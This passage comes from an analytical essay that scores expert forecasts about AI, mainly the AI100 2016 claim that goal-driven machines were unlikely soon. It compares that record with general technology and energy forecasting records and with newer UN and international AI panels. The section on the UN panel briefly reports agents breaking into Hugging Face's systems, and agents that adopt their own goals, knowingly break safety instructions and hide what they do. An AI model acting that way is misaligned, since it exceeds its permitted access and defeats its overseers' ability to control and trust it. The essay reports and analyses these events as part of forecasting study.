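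The choice between the longer and shorter records depends partly on what AI still lacked. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from enough work and money, from "insight", progress that needs a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well, but insight is much harder. Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, and mathematicians rarely tried to predict when it would be solved. The longer record was more relevant if machines with lasting goals needed an insight that had escaped researchers for sixty years, and the shorter one was more relevant if they mostly needed more of what had worked since 2012.

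Some evidence for grind was available in 2016. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score, using the same method for each game, and AlphaGo won its match against Lee Sedol about a year later. These programs chose actions for their effects, so they were closer to the panel's subject than software that labels photographs. Researchers were also using more computing power. The winning image-recognition network of 2012 was trained on two graphics processors, while DeepMind used fifty for AlphaGo's networks. OpenAI didn't publish its measurement of this growth across the field until 2018, but a panel of AI researchers could have collected some figures itself.

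This evidence did not justify relying entirely on the 2012 count, because people supplied the scores and every game ended. But even a modest shift would have mattered. Suppose the panel had started with 10% weight on the 2012 count and 90% on the 1956 count, which would have given an estimate of about 24% for 2030. If it then judged the game-playing programs and the growth in computing to be three times as likely if the 2012 count was right as if the 1956 count was right, the odds between the two counts would have moved from 1:9 to 3:9. The estimate would have risen to 32%, slightly above what most of Wark's respondents meant by "unlikely". These weights are invented, but the panel could have done such a calculation in a few minutes and shown readers what its confidence depended on.

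So far the long count has the better score on the mixed reading, which requires a lasting goal but only weak intent. No such machine had appeared by 2021, so the long count's Brier score for that deadline is 0.006 and the short count's is 0.25. For 2026 the result depends on what value to give a partial outcome, which is disputed. If the value is 0.25, meaning the event mostly did not happen, the long count scores 0.01 and the short count 0.17. If it is 0.75, meaning the event mostly did happen, the long count scores 0.37 and the short count 0.01.

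### How technology forecasts have scored

The panels could also have asked how well people forecast technology in general. Studies of long-range forecasts report success rates as high as 76% and as low as 14%, largely because they define success differently. (Energy and population forecasters have cleaner records, since agencies publish the figures they were trying to predict.)

The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge each on a scale from 0 to 1. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world was selling it, using it experimentally or had a fully tested prototype. This generous rule ignores how widely armies had adopted the technology. Kott and Perconti also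 removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into "will be available", so the results don't measure the forecasters' calibration.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so AI's founders, who expected events too early, were not typical of technology forecasters.

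Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, and could verify 435 of the forecasts. This time accuracy did not fall as the horizon grew. One reason may be that the rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts, such as three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one.

Mullins found that forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, below the 21% Mullins calculated for a random guess. This is weak evidence against expert panels, because all but one of the verified expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964, and the gap between the expert forecasts and guessing was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the study's failures were odd, such as its prediction that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon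 by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. In any case, the AI100 panel had no trend to extrapolate for machine goals, since METR did not publish its time horizons until 2025.

| Study | Forecasts | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | Technology available somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, various horizons | Date within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
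| Mullins | 128 on technology, ten years or more | Date within 30% of the horizon | 37% |

Forecasts about computing have done better than most. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reported how a panel judged a hundred innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. The panel rated fewer than half of them good and timely forecasts, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Albright attributed the difference to the fact that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. If the AI100 panel had used computing as its reference class, it would have had more reason to expect ambitious software than self-driving cars, which is nearly the reverse of what it forecast.

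Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. He found the results disappointing. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) mainly concludes that little can be learned from past forecasts. Many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple method to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether a successful forecast had been difficult to make. Muehlhauser also doubted the random-guess figures. The 21% figure assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period, which is a poor model for something like population growth.

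### Forecasts that something will not happen

The panels' best-known forecasts were negative, but the studies that scored past forecasts covered almost entirely positive ones. Mullins states that the data contained no forecasts that an event would not happen before a given time. Kott and Perconti scored about five negative forecasts, such as that laser weapons would not be available on vehicles or aircraft and that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, but they published no separate scores for these. The network forecast was plainly wrong, since troops were receiving live video from drones long before 2020.

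Kott and Perconti also describe a 1981 study that tested both positive and negative forecasts. Its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen predictions were right, but the summary doesn't give a breakdown of the five errors, so the data can't show which kind of forecast does better. The errors could all have been negative forecasts, which would mean that those were right only 44% of the time and the positive ones always, or the reverse.

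Negative forecasts should be right more often than positive ones in a simple count, because most imaginable inventions do not arrive by any particular date. In the Mullins data, 81 of the 128 technology forecasts failed. Someone who had denied that each event would happen near its predicted date would have been right 63% of the time without knowing anything about technology. But experts usually deny only what other people consider plausible, and nobody has measured how often those denials turn out to be right.

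Under Mullins's coding rules, "near future" and "soon" both mean one to five years. If the AI100 panel's hedges are read this way, its forecasts about machine goals and self-driving transport both had a deadline of 2021, and only the forecast about machine goals was right.

None of these success rates account for technologies that the forecasts left out but that later appeared. Kott and Perconti consider such an omission as serious as a false promise, because a country may face a weapon it never prepared for. Scoring omissions would require listing the important technologies that did arrive and checking who had mentioned each one beforehand. The list for the 2020s would include software agents built from language models, which none of the panels described.

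## How membership, audience and consensus rules shaped the reports

A panel can misjudge a technology because it starts from the wrong record or because it has reasons to prefer a calm answer. Most members of the AAAI and AI100 panels worked in the field they were assessing, and both panels wanted to correct fears they considered exaggerated. Evidence of whether this biased their forecasts can come from the panels' aims, their membership, and what members said outside the agreed text.

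### Reassurance as an aim

The 2009 AAAI panel's subgroup on the pace and control of AI also advised on what to tell the public. According to Horvitz and Selman, it suggested "outreach and communication" about how unlikely the radical outcomes were, education about AI's promise, and a return to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". It called these outcomes unlikely although no one had yet done the research that some panellists wanted on the likelihood of an intelligence explosion.

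Horvitz brought a similar concern to AI100, writing in his 2014 plan for the project that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He thought studies could reduce these anxieties by showing that a feared outcome was infeasible, or by guiding work to make it less likely. He also asked whether fear of losing control might slow or stop valuable research. But he left the main questions open, including whether such outcomes were possible and how they might come about.

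The 2016 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence put its forecast about machine goals in the same paragraph as a warning about fear. If society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the panel wrote, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and hold up work on its safety. Elsewhere the panel said that inappropriate regulation would be a "tragic mistake", complained of "scare-mongering", and agreed that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided. Anyone who expected machines with lasting goals of their own would have had a reason to want general rules, so the forecast supported the panel's policy advice. This does not show which came first, because people who honestly see no danger will also oppose rules against it.

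Some of the panel's other advice is hard to explain as an effort to protect industry. It wanted governments to hire AI experts so that officials would not simply trust what companies told them, and it wanted legal obstacles removed for academics and journalists who take companies' AI systems apart to study them. It also reported that Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied against being classed as critical infrastructure, although one of its members worked for X, a research company owned by Google's parent.

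The report had four intended audiences: the public, industry, governments, and AI researchers with their funders. Its statement about goals, "not likely in the near future", is a reasonable answer for someone worried by films about killer robots, but not for a government deciding whether to fund research on control.

### Members, employers and money

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants in the 2009 study, and nine of them were among the 24 people behind AI100's 2016 report. Five sat on the report's panel of seventeen: Peter Stone (the chair), Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe. The other four, Barbara Grosz, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell, were on the seven-member standing committee, which set the panel's charge and recruited Stone.

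This overlap reduces what the second report adds to the first. If *n* equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them is only as useful as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. Suppose the correlation between the AAAI, AI100 and JASON reports is 0.5 (an invented figure, but JASON did rely partly on AI100). The three reports are then worth 1.5 independent ones. An official who counted three expert bodies in agreement would have had about half the evidence that the number suggests.

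Thirteen of the AI100 panellists worked at universities. Rodney Brooks was at Rethink Robotics, Ece Kamar at Microsoft Research and Astro Teller at X, while Etzioni ran a non-profit institute. Horvitz, who sat on the standing committee, also worked for Microsoft. University staff had less money at stake than company staff, but they too would have suffered if public fear had led to cuts in research budgets.

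Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded AI100's endowment. Because the endowment is permanent, the panel did not have to please a sponsor who might not renew a grant, but Horvitz himself sat on the committee that framed the study. None of this shows that a donor or an employer changed the text of the report.

The panels also offered their members no reward for accuracy. A simple model shows why this might matter. Suppose a panellist believes that a danger has probability *p* and has to choose a probability *q* to announce. Let *w* be how much the panellist cares about being right, and *c* the cost of sounding alarmed, such as ridicule from colleagues. If the panellist measures error as the Brier score does, the best choice of *q* minimises

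*w*(*q* − *p*)² + *cq*,

which gives *q* = *p* − *c*/(2*w*).

With *p* at 20%, *c* at 0.1 and *w* at 1, the panellist announces 15%. If *w* falls to 0.25, the panellist announces zero, even though the belief and the penalty for alarm have not changed. In a forecasting tournament, public scores keep *w* high. On a panel, *w* depends on conscience and professional pride, which may be strong. If alarm brings attention or grants, *c* is negative and the panellist announces a figure above *p*.

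### What a consensus text leaves out

Maria Ressa, a journalist, co-chairs the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. She said at a UN briefing in July 2026 that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Suppose ten panellists put the chance of some danger at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, an average of 8.9%. If all ten must agree that the risk is *at least* some figure, the highest figure they can all accept is 1%, set by the calmest members, but if they must agree that it is *at most* some figure, the lowest they can all accept is 40%, set by the most worried member. A consensus rule therefore favours whoever is least willing to sign the kind of sentence being drafted, who is not always the calmest member.

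The AI100 sentence about goals said that something was not likely, so a strict consensus rule should have given the panel's most worried member a veto over it. That would make the sentence better evidence than an average of the members' views, but only if the panel included worried people and they used the veto. The wording was also loose enough that a member who thought the chance was 40% could have signed it. Grosz and Stone also say the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered extreme.

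At least one senior member of the AAAI panel accepted a text that was more skeptical of radical outcomes than he was. David McAllester had chaired the subgroup that recommended telling people about the low likelihood of such outcomes. Asked later whether the panel had made progress in sharing its reasons, he replied that many people had supported the wording. He personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen. Horvitz, asked in a radio interview whether the idea of a singularity was ridiculous, said there was a mix of views and that he had "mixed feelings" himself. "Overall skepticism" may have been a fair summary of the group, but readers could not have learned from it that two of the panel's leaders had these doubts.

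Climate science offers a better test of this effect, because measurements eventually show what a consensus left out. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, in effect counting it as zero, because scientists did not understand it well enough to quantify it. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues objected in *The Limits of Consensus* (Science, 2007), arguing that policymakers also need to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down.

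In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Their examples included predictions of Arctic ozone loss and of sea level, which rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been less than 2. They attributed the bias mainly to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism, which can produce it without any dishonesty. They acknowledged that some predictions, though fewer, had been too dramatic. Because they selected their cases, the examples show that the bias exists but not how common it is.

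AI researchers share those norms, and in 2009 they too faced public predictions that they considered wild. But the AI100 panel had no measurements of machine goals, so it had no equivalent of the ice-sheet problem, in which a known effect was left out because the numbers were uncertain. The climate cases make it more plausible that drafting softened the AI100 text, but they can't show that it did.

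### The case for honest belief

Bart Selman chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The panel found the warnings, which had come from outside the field, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a "good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating.

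Selman's main explanation was that machines had started to see and hear. He said that Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, had driven "blind". Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that other systems would supply the perception, and such systems now existed. He noted that the field had not predicted deep learning's success and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

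Selman's account suggests that researchers' views followed the evidence. They became more concerned just as companies were investing in AI on a scale that he said the field had never seen. If money had been the main influence, they should have become calmer. But his remark about outsiders suggests that experts may also err by discounting a warning because of who gives it. His account also makes the calm of the 2016 report a little more surprising, since the AI100 panel wrote it about two years after the change he described. Selman was not on that panel or its standing committee.

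Surveys in 2016 also support the explanation that panel members reported what they believed, because researchers who did not have to reassure the public gave broadly similar answers. The surveys do not rule out a bias shared by the whole field.

The White House's National Science and Technology Council wrote that many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016), who had written a book on superintelligent machines, argued that the first appearance of life was a better comparison. He suspected that the officials knew this and had chosen the weaker one "to avoid alarming the public", but his only evidence was the intelligence of the people involved. The council's report also included expert estimates that general AI could arrive as early as 2030 and described signs for officials to watch for.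 Officials who wanted to hide the possibility would probably have left those out.

### Telling incentives from honest error

If the panels were promoting their field, their mistakes should understate the danger and overstate the benefit. The AI100 forecast about self-driving cars does overstate the benefit, but the panel also doubted that machines would match people at complex reasoning and creative expression, which a promoter would be unlikely to do. It was also cautious about home robots and radiology, and was mostly right. This pattern looks more like honest misjudgement of which problems were hard. It is weaker evidence about the sentence on goals, because doubting that machines could reason also made them seem less dangerous.

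Drafts would be more informative. Horvitz's plan for AI100 included a public archive at Stanford of "reports, deliberations, and related materials". If "not likely" was already in the first draft of the sentence, the panel's members probably believed it. If the wording began as "uncertain" and became more reassuring in each version without new evidence, the audience is a better explanation. Members' private probability estimates from early 2016 would be even more informative than the drafts.

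Researchers could also test how an audience affects today's experts. They might ask 200 AI researchers for the probability that an agent will resist its operator in some specified way by 2030, after telling a random half that a newspaper will print their names and answers. The difference between the two groups' averages would measure the effect. If the averages matched and the forecast still proved wrong, the error would lie in what the field believes. The experiment could not show what panellists thought in 2016, but it would show how large the effect can be.

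On the available evidence, incentives explain the reports' tone better than their content. The AI100 panel wanted to calm people, which helps explain why it printed a reassuring sentence about goals without giving reasons or a probability. But its members may simply have believed the sentence.

### How newer panels work

In two more recent projects, groups of experts also assess AI. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and about thirty countries back it. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa.

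| | AI100 (2016) | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | One agreed text | Describes points on which experts disagree | Has a mandate to document disagreements; members agree "broadly" |
| Probability | "Not likely" | Says that opinion on loss of control varies greatly | Says that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" |
| Updates | Every five years | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics |
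| Agents | Machines with lasting goals are not likely soon | Agents leave people less chance to step in before harm occurs | Training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own |

Both newer projects reveal more about disagreement than the AI100 sentence did. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* said experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but differed greatly about the next several years. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes a notice that no member is expected to endorse every point, but the notice does not show who disagreed with what, or how many did.

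Neither project has solved the problem of hedges. "Grows significantly", for example, doesn't specify a starting level, a final level or a date. A fixed scale would help, like the IPCC's, where "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%.

More frequent updates are a clearer improvement. The UN panel's July report said that if the current trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. By November, METR had measured time horizons of more than three working days. AI100's readers had to wait five years for a correction, whereas the UN panel published a brief on agents in September, and UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* presents another from November. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The drawback of this speed is less time for writing. Ressa said the panel wrote its July report in about a month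 and a half.

The UN panel also keeps policy advice out of its reports. Bengio told the July briefing that when facts and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted", and mentioned the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. This rule would have barred the AI100 panel from putting its views on regulation next to its forecasts. Members of the UN panel promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and the UN does not review their findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

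The rule keeps policy advocacy out of the panel's documents more than it keeps the panel's members out of advocacy. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026, two days after the brief on agents appeared, Bengio called for the licensing of advanced AI. He had said openly that he and Ressa took part in policy debates outside the panel. An alarming finding supports the case for licensing, just as a calm one supported the AI100 panel's opposition to general regulation. Alarm can also attract attention and research money. There is no sign that any of this changed the brief, but anyone who suspects the AI100 panel because of its policy views has as much reason to suspect the brief.

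Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the UN panel in February 2026 with the words "Less hype, less fear," according to SpaceDaily. This message was much like AI100's, but the panel's first reports were alarming, which suggests that a wish to calm people does not determine what a panel will find.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's neutral-sounding definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who build it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, similarly argue that the panel's September brief on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They also criticise the panel as opaque. Its July report lists members' countries but not their employers, which AI100 did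 list.

The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel's "default interpretation" was that OpenAI had overlooked basic security, which is close to what Tucker and colleagues say. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt "goals of their own", knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also said this uncertainty was not a sign that agents would stay controllable. AI100 did not give the public this warning in 2016.

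The phrase "goals of their own" is nearly as vague as AI100's. If it includes steps an agent works out for itself while doing an assigned task, such as getting past a security barrier, the UN panel's finding and AI100's forecast can both be true.

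## What scored energy forecasts show

Energy forecasters have less room than AI panels to argue about whether they were right, because they publish a number for each future year and a statistical agency later publishes the actual figure. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), part of the Department of Energy, does both. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* projects American energy production, use and prices decades ahead, and the agency regularly compares its old outlooks with what happened.

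Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complained in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely review their own past work, although doing so could show them why it succeeded or failed.

### How the agency measures its errors

The most recent review with full tables of errors is EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022). It uses the main projection, called the Reference case, from the outlooks since 1994. For each year, EIA averages the projections' percentage errors, ignoring whether each projection was too high or too low. If the real figure was 10 and three outlooks had projected 11, 12 and 13, the errors are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the average is 20%.

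The agency also counts how many projections were too high, which can reveal a bias. It measures the spread of the errors at each distance by their standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical error lies from the average error. The table shows six quantities, with distances counted from the first year each outlook projected. The last three rows cover outlooks from 2007 onward.

| Quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high | Spread at 1 year | At 5 years | At 10 years |
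|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 80% | 5.3% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% | 11.5% | 22.8% | 15.0% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Total energy use is fairly easy to project because cars, appliances and factory equipment last for years. Prices are much harder to project, and forecasts of the crude oil price were off by about 46% on average. The average error for net petroleum imports was 488%, partly because imports fell to zero and then turned into exports, and even a small error is a large percentage of a number close to zero.

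All six of the ten-year solar projections were between 81% and 95% too low. Because they missed by similar amounts, their spread was only 6%, which is smaller than the 8% for total energy use but doesn't indicate greater accuracy.

Publishing the tables also lets readers catch mistakes in the review. For example, EIA wrote that its projections of gas-fired electricity had been about 20% too high, but its table shows that only 8% of them were too high by any amount.

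### The solar projections

American solar generation grew from about 1 billion kilowatt-hours in 2006 to 164 billion in 2021. The next table shows what successive outlooks projected for 2016 and 2021, in billions of kilowatt-hours.

| Outlook | For 2016 | For 2021 | Growth over those five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2009 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 0.7 |
| 2011 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 0.6 |
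| 2013 | 35.3 | 37.6 | 2.3 |
| 2015 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 9.1 |
| 2016 | 51.2 | 115.1 | 63.9 |
| Actual | 54.9 | 163.7 | 108.8 |

The agency raised its projections several times, but until 2016 it kept expecting growth to nearly stop in the second half of the decade. Generation rose by at least 13 billion kilowatt-hours in each of those years, and by 33 billion in 2021.

Much of the error came from the Reference case's rule of assuming that existing laws stay in force and temporary policies end on schedule. The main federal tax credit for solar power was due to shrink after 2016, but Congress extended it in December 2015, and the projection for 2021 more than doubled in the next outlook. The extension may not explain the whole change, since the agency was also revising how it modelled renewable energy. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) lists other causes of the long-running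 underestimate, including rapidly falling costs and state rules that required utilities to buy renewable power.

Extrapolating past growth, a much cruder method, would have done better. Solar generation grew by a factor of 5.6 between 2006 and 2011. Assuming the same growth in each of the next two five-year periods gives about 176 billion kilowatt-hours for 2021, which is 7% too high. The 2012 outlook projected 24 billion, which is 85% too low. The extrapolation's accuracy was partly luck, though. Applied one year later, to growth between 2007 and 2012, the same method gives about 450 billion, nearly three times the real figure. That is still closer, as a ratio, than the 2013 outlook, which was too low by a factor of more than four.

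EIA points out that its percentage errors for solar power are large mainly because solar generation was small. Its solar projections missed by 38 billion kilowatt-hours on average, and its coal projections by 513 billion. That explanation holds for the early years, but the 2007 outlook's solar projection for 2021 was 160 billion kilowatt-hours too low, a shortfall equal to about a tenth of what the country's gas plants generated that year. A technology too small to affect today's totals can matter a great deal fifteen years later, and in 2016 software agents were about as marginal in AI as solar panels had been in electricity.

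The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has faced similar criticism over its projections of global solar power. Critics have charted how successive editions of its outlook showed yearly additions of solar capacity levelling off, while actual additions kept rising. The agency has replied that its scenarios are not forecasts.

### If the law stays the same

The American agency, EIA, says the same about its own work. In 2022 it described its projections as "not statements of what will happen" but of what it believed would happen under specific assumptions. By 2026 it had changed "would" to "could", a weaker claim. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) also lists a "Counterfactual Baseline", which is the new name for the Reference case, according to Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*.

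The defence is partly right, because "Solar power will reach 18 billion kilowatt-hours if the tax credit ends" is not false if the credit continues. But many readers need a forecast and have nothing better to use. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, note that policy analysts often treat such projections as forecasts, with little or no discussion of the uncertainty. The defence also applies only to errors caused by the assumption. Cheaper panels, for example, would have increased solar generation under the old law too.

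The AI100 panel's "not likely in the near future" is also hard to prove wrong, but it is less useful than a conditional projection. The energy agency published its assumptions, so a reader in 2012 who expected Congress to extend the tax credit knew which way to adjust the number. The panel stated no condition, although its forecast depended on what companies chose to build. If it had stated that condition, readers could have watched for a change in what companies were building.

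### Forecasts for the year 2000

*What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) examined energy forecasts that looked more than two decades ahead. Many forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s ended their forecasts in 2000 because it is a round number. The United States consumed 103 exajoules of energy that year (an exajoule is about 278 billion kilowatt-hours). The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules. One of the people who wrote it helped lower the figure to 172 in 1975, and a 1979 economic model gave 168.

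The forecast of 201 assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. Working back from that figure implies that actual growth was a little over 1% a year. Over 28 years, the gap of two and a half percentage points made the forecast almost twice the real figure.

The 1979 forecast overestimated energy use by more than 60%, even though the oil and electricity prices it assumed turned out to be about right. The error therefore can't be blamed on those assumptions, and the model itself was wrong. One explanation that Craig and colleagues report is that the model could not represent technology improving in response to events.

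Some forecasts were right for the wrong reasons. A 1963 study correctly predicted energy use in 1980 because it expected too little growth before the embargo and too much afterwards, and the errors cancelled out. Its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high. In 1976 the energy analyst Amory Lovins published a scenario that matched total use in 2000 almost exactly, and scoring on that total alone would rank him as the best forecaster of the decade. But the scenario had energy use falling by then, when it was rising, and no nuclear power, which the country still had. Lovins wanted to show that a low-energy future was possible, and did not present the scenario as the most likely outcome.

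Craig and colleagues chose well-known examples, so their percentages don't measure how accurate such forecasts usually were. But they also plotted the actual figure against dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, taken from a government review, and it fell at the very bottom of the range of forecasts. Almost every forecaster had thought so low a figure implausible, so the forecasters were overconfident and their forecasts were too high.

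Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which nearly 200 energy experts graded the analytical strength of well-known energy studies from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's work an E on average, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. Without outcomes to check, the experts seem to have graded studies largely by whether they agreed with them, which suggests why forecasts are worth scoring.

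Craig and colleagues also doubt that anyone can properly validate a long-range energy model. They borrow four conditions for validation: the thing modelled must be observable, its structure must stay constant over time, it must not depend on conditions the model leaves out, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Long-range energy models fail the second and third. Forecasts about machine goals fail all four. They fail the first because people do not agree on how to observe a machine's goal, and the fourth because people had collected almost no data by 2016.

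### Experts against simple trends

Experts could forecast better than a trend line by noticing that conditions are about to change. Surveys on energy technology costs show how this has worked in practice.

In 2015 researchers asked wind-power experts how far costs would fall. Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and published the results in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Costs had fallen much faster in those five years than the experts predicted in the first survey. In the second, experts expected costs to fall another 37% to 49% by 2050, which would leave them 50% below the level predicted in 2015. Because experts gave numbers in both surveys, readers can measure how much the forecasts changed.

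Meng, Way and colleagues made a broader comparison, covering six energy technologies, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They generated forecasts as if made in various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019. Their models used one of two rules. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever installed doubles. If that percentage is 20% and total installations grow from 10 to 80 gigawatts, which is three doublings, cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of its starting level.

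The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 costs more often than the experts' did, and their central estimates were closer, but both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. When Meng and colleagues produced forecasts for 2030, the experts were generally more confident than the models, giving narrower ranges, even though they had been less accurate for 2019. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre, warns that governments relying on such forecasts may be overestimating the cost of cutting emissions.

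Six technologies and one final year are not much evidence. Wright's law also needs a figure for future installations, which the solar outlooks got wrong. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) tested similar methods on the past costs of more than 50 technologies. Their cost forecasts also depend on how much people install. They add that most models of energy and the economy have underestimated the spread of renewable technologies and overestimated their cost.

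### Building a range from past errors

A forecaster who publishes only one number can still give readers a range if there is a record of earlier misses. Kaack and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on 18 quantities from the *Annual Energy Outlook*. The one that worked best most often assumes that future errors will follow a bell curve, centred on the new projection and as wide as the past errors. A small invented example shows the steps:

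1. An agency has made five forecasts at a distance of five years. The errors were +5%, −7%, +4%, −3% and +1%, where the error is the forecast divided by the actual figure, minus one.
2. The errors average zero. Their squares add up to 100, and dividing by four (one less than the number of errors) gives 25. The square root of this is the standard deviation, 5%.
3. On a bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, which here means an error between −6.4% and +6.4%.
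4. The agency now forecasts 1,000 units. The actual figure equals the forecast divided by one plus the error, so the 80% prediction interval runs from 1,000/1.064 = 940 to 1,000/0.936 = 1,068.

Prices need a different calculation because they can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. Kaack and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to the actual price. According to EIA, the standard deviation of this measure for crude oil, five years ahead, is 0.617. The 80% interval therefore runs from the forecast divided by e^(1.28 × 0.617), or 2.2, to the forecast multiplied by 2.2. For a forecast of $80 a barrel, that is about $36 to $176. The agency's record doesn't support a much narrower range, though an investor may find this one too wide to be useful.

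To compare methods, Kaack and colleagues used a relative of the Brier score called the continuous ranked probability score:

∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the stated probability that the result will be at most *x*, *y* is the actual result, and the bracket equals 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "will the result be at most *x*?" A narrow range improves the score, but only if the result falls inside or near it.

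Kaack and colleagues set the widths using errors up to 2002 and tested them on outlooks from 2003 to 2014. The outlooks' own ranges came from running the model with high and low values for inputs such as economic growth. On average, these ranges contained the actual figure only 14% of the time. The bell curve based on past errors scored better than the agency's scenarios across the 18 quantities.

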